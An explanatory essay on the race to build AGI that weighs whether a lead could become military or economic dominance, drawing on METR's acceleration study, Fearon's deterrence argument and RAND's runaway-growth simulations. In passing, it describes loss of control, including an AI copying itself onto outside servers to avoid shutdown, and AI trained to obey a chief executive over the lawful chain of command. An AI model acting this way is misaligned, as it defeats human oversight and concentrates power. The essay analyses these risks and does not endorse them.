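# The race for a decisive AGI lead: why the expected prize may drive extreme risk-taking and concentrate power

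## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build highly capable AI before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Many people in and around the industry expect whoever builds it first to gain unprecedented wealth and military power. Some people have argued for more than a decade that this expectation is itself dangerous. If the prize looks large enough, developers and governments may take risks they would otherwise refuse, and if one of them wins, a handful of people may hold power that nobody else can check.

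Written out, the argument has six steps:

1. The first to build AGI gains a large lead over everyone else.
2. The lead turns into lasting military or economic dominance.
3. Important actors believe both of these things, and the belief is enough to drive their conduct even if it is false.
4. Safety work costs time.
5. So actors accept risks they would otherwise refuse.
6. The result is disaster or war, or a winner with unchecked power.

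The case for racing depends heavily on steps 1 and 2, which are forecasts. Although it rejects the conclusion, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs that case from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to dominate all rivals; a nation's security depends on who obtains that advantage; and some rival is already racing or soon will be. If any one of these assumptions is false, much of the urgency to race disappears.

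Step 3 matters so much because the danger doesn't depend on the prize being real. A government that sees even a modest probability of a rival's future dominance has a reason to hurry, and hurrying causes accidents either way. Showing that an AGI lead would soon disappear would rebut steps 1 and 2, but the rest of the argument would still hold, at least until the racers were persuaded. Measuring the lead may not reassure them either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, reports that people in Washington said a bigger lead over China would let the US slow down more comfortably, but that none of them could say how big it would have to be.

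On step 4, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. A race also leaves less time for alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. A serious objection is that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and may one day need them to help with the research, so slowing AI down could also slow safety work. This weakens the case for slowing all AI development, but it gives a developer with a finished model little reason to skip another three months of testing.

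The argument becomes alarming at step 5. In a 2025 strategy paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that fear of lagging behind could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The pressure also appears among people with far less at stake. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and a taste for risk alone could not explain their unsafe choices.

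### The main terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The looser definition given above requires a system to do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled people, so that one system could do the desk work of an engineer, a lawyer and a research scientist. People disagree about whether the best models of late 2026 meet even this looser definition. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Any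 AI strong enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage would serve as the finish line of the race, whether or not it counted as AGI.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. For example, such a system might do in weeks the weapons research that now takes a national laboratory decades.

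An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that might follow once AI does most of the research that improves AI. One generation of models writes the code and runs the experiments for the next, which then does the same work better and faster. A lead can be measured in calendar time or in capability, and an intelligence explosion would turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. At an ordinary pace, a company six months ahead of its rival is ahead by half a year's worth of progress. If AI doing the research made progress ten times faster, the same six months would contain five years' worth, at least until the rival's own speed-up began. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything outside the laboratory.

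*Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them. Even without malice, a system might copy itself onto outside servers because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task.

The *expected value* of a gamble is what it is worth on average, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 10 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $100 billion, even though it will most likely earn nothing. The same reasoning can make haste look sensible in the race for AGI, because a large enough prize can outweigh a low chance of winning it.

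### Three harms that need separating

Step 6 packs three outcomes into one line, and discussions of the race often slide from one to another.

One danger is an accident, in which a developer in a hurry releases, or merely runs, a system it does not understand and loses control of it. Everyone suffers, including the developer. This can happen if the AI is powerful and has the wrong goals, even if nobody had a realistic hope of dominance.

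A war over the race could come earlier, conceivably before anyone has built AGI. A state that is falling behind and expects its rival to become unbeatable may prefer to strike while it still can. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this would happen, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow sharply if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

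Another harm could arise if someone wins the race. In this case the AI works as its owners intended, and they can use it against everyone else. Foreign conquest is the familiar example, but Rendall and colleagues add that a US monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. Unlike the other two harms, this one requires steps 1 and 2 to be true.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also list slower dangers such as a gradual handover of society to AI systems, stress that such risks rest on substantially different assumptions. Believing that alignment will be easy, for example, gives someone little reason to stop worrying about war. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Progress in alignment makes an accident less likely, but it also gives a would-be ruler a more dependable tool. A long lead gives a careful developer time for safety tests, but it may also frighten a rival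 into attacking and make the winner harder to challenge. Any proposal to make the race safer therefore has to be checked against each harm separately.

### How the argument developed

The modern version of the argument begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report assumes that the first true AI would be immensely powerful and uses a small mathematical model to show how each competing team could then gain by skimping on precautions. In the model, more hostility between teams increases the danger, and so, to the modellers' surprise, does better information about one another's abilities. The model shows what follows from steps 1 and 2 but is not evidence for them.

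Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from the idea that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on superintelligent machines in the same way. Bostrom also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination.

Readers contested the idea that autumn in Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant proposed the Manhattan Project as the model case, arguing that the United States could have ruled the world if it had used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived far heavier losses in 1941 and 1942. Grace argued that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group inside the project would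 have found domination much harder.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that grew economically dominant would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it caught most of the world by surprise. Views on step 2 still depend mainly on whether people expect such a jump. Those who expect an intelligence explosion tend to find the step plausible, while those who expect gradual progress see AI as one more source of national strength.

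For about ten years this was a debate among specialists. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it into policy with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The essays argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States should race to stay ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Later that year a commission advising the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

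By 2026 the dispute had moved on to whether the leaders could slow down without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Rendall and colleagues question whether two countries are racing at all. They write that China does not obviously talk or act as though it were racing to build superintelligence, and that the US would hardly have repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China if it were determined to win. But they also expect that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, as step 3 describes.

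### The competitors in December 2026

The three leading AI companies are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls them the largest engines of AI innovation, ahead of any government. Their ranking changes from month to month. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Fable reaches that score only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leaders all tie at 62, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Using a different test, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first but finds it weak at software engineering.

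Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, before Fable 5.2 came out, the best OpenAI model scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and the best Anthropic model scored 164. From March 2023 to November 2025, the top score in Epoch AI's data rose from about 126 to 154, a little under one point a month. At that rate, OpenAI's two-point lead equals roughly two months of progress.

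The gap between countries is wider. China's main developers are the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model in late November, scored 47 against Fable's 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the newest estimate, from December 2026, puts the gap at six to seven months by release date. The article would add about two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

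Some measures make the race look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3 per cent behind in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to show. The estimates in months compare many tests, so they deserve more weight.

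China's position also depends heavily on its rivals' work. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than most people suppose, because its followers would have less to copy. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him putting the American lead at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts".

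## When a lead in AI would become military dominance

Every month of lead counts only if months can turn into a much larger advantage. The largest proposed prize is Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, which would make complete world domination possible. People who talk about winning the AI race often mean something much smaller.

A *technical lead* means only having better models. Anthropic had the top score in November 2026 but still had no power to direct Google. A *first-mover advantage* is the ordinary benefit of arriving early, such as loyal customers or a say in technical standards, and rivals with a good product can erode it. *Hegemony* is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. A hegemon is the strongest state of its time and writes many of the rules, as the United States did after the Cold War, but other states can refuse to follow them and survive. If a state or company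 held a decisive strategic advantage, others could refuse only for as long as it allowed them to.

Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can stop anyone from threatening its position. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to build a singleton, but could also decline to, as the United States arguably did during its brief nuclear monopoly. A singleton could also form without anyone winning a race, since Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government as well as a tyranny or a single dominant AI.

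Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that supporters of racing tend to conflate: that AI capable of giving a superpower this kind of advantage is possible in principle, and that the United States could build it under present conditions, soon enough to justify the cost. Only the second is a reason to hurry, and it depends heavily on how fast a lead of a few months could grow.

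### How months become years

A six-month lead becomes five years' worth of progress if the leader's research speeds up tenfold, but only one year's worth if it speeds up twofold. This calculation multiplies the calendar lead by the speed-up, and it holds only if the rival stays at the ordinary pace for all six months, until it too has a model that can do most of its research.

When the rival's own speed-up begins, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. The rival is still six months behind, which at the new pace amounts to five years of progress. If each generation of models speeds up research more than the last one did, the gap keeps widening even after both developers have automated it.

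The sum is very sensitive to its assumptions, as a few variations show:

| What happens after the leader automates its research | Leader's gap when the rival reaches the same point |
|---|---|
| Research continues at the ordinary speed | 6 months' worth of progress |
| Research runs twice as fast | 1 year's worth |
| Research runs ten times as fast | 5 years' worth |
| Research runs ten times as fast for two months, then twice as fast | 2 years and 4 months' worth |
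| Research runs ten times as fast, but the rival already works at five times the ordinary speed | 1 year's worth |

The last row probably matters most. No developer is likely to go from unaided research to full automation overnight, and a rival six months behind would have models nearly as good as the leader's. If those models already made the rival's research five times faster, it would finish the remaining six months of work in about five weeks. The gap depends on the ratio between the two speeds, so it would be larger if the leader jumped ahead suddenly than if the whole industry automated gradually.

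Diminishing returns also shrink the gap. The easiest discoveries come first, and experiments need chips and time no matter how quickly a model writes the code. If programming takes up half of a research team's hours and AI makes it instantaneous, the team can spend all its time on the other half of its work. Its output doubles, but further improvements in programming won't raise it again. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this kind of reasoning in July 2026 to explain why speeding up researchers need not speed up progress equally, although some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the modelling.

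A rival can also steal the leader's progress instead of repeating it. If progress sped up tenfold, a rival that copied the leader's model after three months would gain two and a half years of progress at once. It would still need computing power to run the model, and Chinese developers have far less than American ones. Followers can also use published methods and distill the leader's public models. A leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model in-house, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

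### The speed-up so far

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them as saying they would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

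That estimate depends on the method used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone produced a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model.

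AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR also thought that causes other than AI doing research had played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. A one-off improvement like this gives its inventor a lead, but it does not keep speeding up later progress as an intelligence explosion would.

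The investigation, recounted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, also found that employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet the company's models were improving only twice as fast. Some of the gap may come from employees overrating their own productivity, since the productivity figure is based on informal polls and interviews. The rest is consistent with bottlenecks, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a tenfold gain in output per researcher as a tenfold gain in progress.

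Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic's lead depends partly on secrets worth stealing. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

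A more important limit for the race is that METR studied only one company, and the size of a lead also depends on how fast rivals are moving. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much as Anthropic, the speed-up has done little to widen the gaps between them. Even if Chinese developers had not sped up at all, a twofold American speed-up would make a lead of six or seven months equal to only 12 to 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. A lead of that size would be valuable, but it is very unlikely to be enough to rule the world.

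The speed-up may grow beyond a factor of two. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would halt further progress within twelve months, though it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as more data came in. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

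Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as possible but not inevitable that this trend will continue until AI designs its own successors unaided. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept the evidence for rapid progress towards automated research but find it less clear how much automation would speed up capabilities. The evidence therefore supports a feedback effect, but one that is still several times weaker than in the five-year example.

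### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

A large lead in AI might produce military dominance in several ways. AI might break into the computer networks that an enemy's forces depend on. It might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that carry the enemy's nuclear weapons, so that a first strike could destroy them, or improve missile defence enough to stop any missiles that survived. It might also help factories produce drones in numbers no other army could match.

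The political scientist James Fearon argues that none of these would let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to superintelligence as well as AGI. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This makes the size of the two armies far less important. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

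By this reasoning, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A richer economy or a better army would not be enough.

A disarming strike against a system with thousands of moving parts has to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each weapon. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate such odds reliably, because nobody has data from comparable attacks. The defender can also use decoys to make the weapons harder to find. The RAND analyst Edward Geist, whose book Fearon cites, argues that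 combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. Fearon adds that if submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, the United States and Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

The weak point in that arithmetic is its assumption that weapons fail independently. A single flaw in a command network might disable many at once, which makes cyber operations the most worrying route. Fearon answers that nuclear states already isolate these systems from outside networks to a significant degree and could do so much more rigorously. A communications outage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical strike or overthrow the government. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer.

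Fearon considers missile defence even less promising. Attackers can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon concedes more on conventional war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If only one side could find every intrusion in its own networks and cripple the enemy's, this could "greatly empower conventional operations", at least for a time, but Fearon does not know whether it is realistic. Once both sides have AGI, he guesses that defenders would gain more, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. Countries also have to manufacture drones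 and train soldiers to use them. The greatest military benefit might therefore go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best, which is largely a political problem.

Timing is the strongest challenge to Fearon's case. Defenders need years to build new submarines or replace their communications, and a rival that made five years of progress in six months might act before they finished. Fearon accepts that such delays could matter in conventional war. But the attacker would also need time to build the hardware for a missile shield or a drone army. Only an attack that relied mostly on software could outpace the defender's preparations. Fearon is thus more convincing on missile defence and drones than on cyber operations, where the outcome would depend on how well each country had isolated its nuclear systems before the lead appeared.

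The argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons, or allies willing to use them on their behalf. A large lead in AI might overwhelm every other state. A country could then become far more dominant than the United States has ever been and still not meet Bostrom's definition, because a few governments could refuse its demands on anything they considered vital.

Even if nuclear weapons were not an obstacle, winning battles would not guarantee control. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the stronger side cared about casualties and its reputation,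 or had little to gain. A ruthless government with obedient machines might accept deaths and condemnation that a democracy would not. But many supporters of racing want the United States to lead so that democratic values prevail, and ruthless methods would defeat that purpose.

### Turning an invention into power

A government needs a lead in AI models, but it also has to put that lead to use before others catch up. AI breakthroughs now come mostly from companies and universities and spread quickly to rivals. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) therefore treats the short period before a discovery spreads as the real opportunity. To use that period, Washington would need institutions that can recognise an important result and develop it into a military capability before other governments do.

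A country could even prefer to come second. In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal the results, and rely on using them better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mueller assumes that major militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely, which would give a follower plenty of time to catch up if its espionage were effective.

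*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how a lead in AGI could become dominance, which it does not treat as automatic. It sets out ways that either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. The possibility of loss matters because the first country to reach AGI may not benefit most. In Mueller's scenario, that country pays for the research and its rival makes more use of it.

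### A company against its own government

Nuclear deterrence works between states, but it does not protect a government from a supplier that its own army depends on. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes this danger in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). Cotra applies the calculation above to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have stayed within a few months of one another.

Power could then shift in two ways. The company might sell its AI to the government, and the police and armed forces would come to rely on it because nothing else could defend them against attacks by other AI systems. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive above the lawful chain of command, the government would be full of agents loyal to someone outside it. Or the company might keep its AI to itself and use its best systems to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

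The second route, in which a company builds its own weapons, faces the same delays as a would-be conqueror. The company would need factories and test sites on the territory of a state that could send police to stop it. Selling to the government would work without a secret army as long as the government had no other supplier, and each purchase would deepen the government's dependence. Segal already describes the leading laboratories as indispensable partners for governments, because the companies hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do.

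Cotra says both routes depend on a fast enough take-off and gives no probabilities. If rivals keep pace, the government can buy from someone else and use one company's AI to check another's. If progress only doubles in speed, a two-month lead is worth just four months of progress, so the other suppliers would still be useful.

Paul Christiano's old objection that a state would seize a dominant firm before the firm could take over the state is also still persuasive. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company taking over the government. Nationalisation would stop the company from overpowering the government, but it would give the executive branch close control over what the most capable AI systems are trained to do.

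## When a lead in AI would become economic dominance

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they don't slow a rival's economic growth. A country with a lead in AI might therefore dominate without attacking anyone, by producing far more than all other countries combined. Aschenbrenner expected something like this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays. He thought growth rates of tens of per cent a year were plausible, and that within ten years the leaders' economies would be far ahead of the rest.

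Economic leads have not usually lasted. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article introducing a longer report of the same name, the RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma points out that Britain tried and failed to stop its industrial machinery from spreading, and that the United States lost its early dominance in semiconductors. Copying an invention usually costs less than making it, so countries behind the frontier can grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

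### Why AGI might break the pattern

If AGI did the cognitive work and robots did the manual work, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. It would not have to wait the twenty or so years it takes to raise and educate a worker, and it could copy the software in moments. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that this loop could make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

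Under exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson illustrates faster-than-exponential growth with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output. Without trade or copying, a country with twice the output would grow twice as fast, and its relative lead would widen for as long as the formula held.

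Chips and electricity limit how many copies of an AI a country can run, but these limits could also protect a leader. The leader can spend its profits from AI on data centres and power stations, which let it run more AI and earn more profit. Widespread use might also help the leader, because using a model in thousands of hospitals and factories produces data about its mistakes. Developers can use that data to improve the model, which then attracts more users.

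### RAND's simulation of a runaway lead

The full RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), published in February, combines these feedbacks and defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which an early lead widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The direction of the gap matters more than its size. A country twice as rich as its rival has no such advantage if the gap is closing, while a country 10 per cent richer may have one if the gap is compounding. The term does not imply that the leader can force others to obey.

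The model follows a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations determine what happens:

- rate of change of *x* = *ax* + *bz*
- rate of change of *z* = *cx* + *dz*

Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use. The numbers *a* and *d* describe how *x* and *z* would each change on their own, and each is negative if its gap would shrink as the follower catches up. The number *b* measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *c* measures how strongly better technology widens use. The lead fades only if *a* + *d* is below zero and *ad* is greater than *bc*.

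Suppose each gap would shrink on its own at 15 per cent a year, halving in under five years. Then *ad* is 0.0225. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, *bc* is 0.04 and the lead grows without limit, even though each gap would have closed on its own. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. A lead could also grow more directly through an intelligence explosion, in which *a* is positive because better AI speeds up AI development.

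A hardware shortage slows the flywheel, but the richer country can also extend its lead by buying more of the scarce hardware. If the rate for the quality and hardware gaps stays at 15 per cent and reinvestment is at a strength that Sytsma equates with about 5 per cent of GDP a year, the lead grows once *b* passes 0.3. Slow investment in the rest of the economy mostly delays the outcome.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and following both leader and follower for 20 years. For each head start, the two converged in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In the rest the lead tended to widen, and in 39 to 62 per cent of all runs the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the two converged.

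A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire GDP for ten years to match one year of that spending. But in the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included self-reinforcing AI progress. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove two. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

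These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of the runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. The upper limit rests on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would be unavailable to the follower. Nobody has measured *b* or *c* for AGI, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1. The average draw of 0.5 is far above the 0.15 at which the lead in the example starts to grow.

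The model also keeps the follower's ability to catch up constant. Sytsma acknowledges that copying might become more rewarding as the gap widens. In that case, fewer leads would run away, and those that did could level off at a large but finite gap. The simulation is therefore more useful for showing that a runaway lead is possible, and for identifying what to measure, than for estimating how likely one is.

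### Why a follower gains by acting early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The stronger policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. At full strength it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets succeeded in 19 per cent of cases without an explosion and under 1 per cent with one.

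Acting earlier helped the follower most against an intelligence explosion, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, though without an explosion, a modest delay made strong denial only slightly less effective.

A follower would have to act before it knew which kind of lead it faced. In Sytsma's illustrative cases, leads that later vanished and those that later grew explosively had grown identically during the head start. A government that took the advice to act early might attack the supply chains of a rival whose lead was about to fade anyway.

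Each side already has some means of doing this. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and a group of advanced economies around the G7 as dominant in chips and cloud computing. It rates the two sides as equal in AI models, though other estimates put China six to seven months behind. China may also care less about that gap. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models, adoption and uses in the physical world. If hardware and deployment matter more than having the best model, China could gain a lasting economic advantage without ever leading at the frontier.

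### How one country could outgrow the rest

If a country that produces 25 per cent of world output, about the share of the United States, grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of world output after 4.7 years and 90 per cent after 14.2 years. Its output would start at a third of the rest of the world's, and that ratio would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The ratio must triple for the country to reach half of world output and rise 27-fold for it to reach 90 per cent.

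| Leader's annual growth | Everyone else's | Years to half of world output | Years to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |

In the second row, the leader's economy grows just as fast, but other countries have bought or copied enough of its technology to grow quickly too. The last row uses a different study, in which RAND researchers estimated that AI able to replace workers completely would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with AI that only assists them. They present this as an upper bound. Even if only the leader had such AI, it would need three decades to reach half of world output.

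So the leader needs extraordinary growth and must keep most of it from spreading, which may be harder than it looks. Davidson points out that the other 75 per cent of the world economy could trade among themselves, and if they had similar AI, they would be the larger bloc and would grow faster. A country could safely act alone only after passing half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

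Leaving the world market would also be expensive. No country makes advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines that print them. Davidson thinks a government might accept a large temporary loss if its economy were about to double every year. By that logic, other countries should worry if the leader starts to withdraw from world trade, even peacefully.

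Davidson's most serious doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer could keep most of the gains, and the next generation of robots would also first appear in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but a ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might shift the business to Chinese companies.

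A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would stop once AI did all the sensitive research, because no human employee would know the secrets and obedient AI systems would not reveal them. This may be true of research methods, but products would be much harder to protect, because a buyer can take a robot apart.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports. Another route is for a small group to seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to block trade that its citizens would have wanted.

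### Whether such growth is possible

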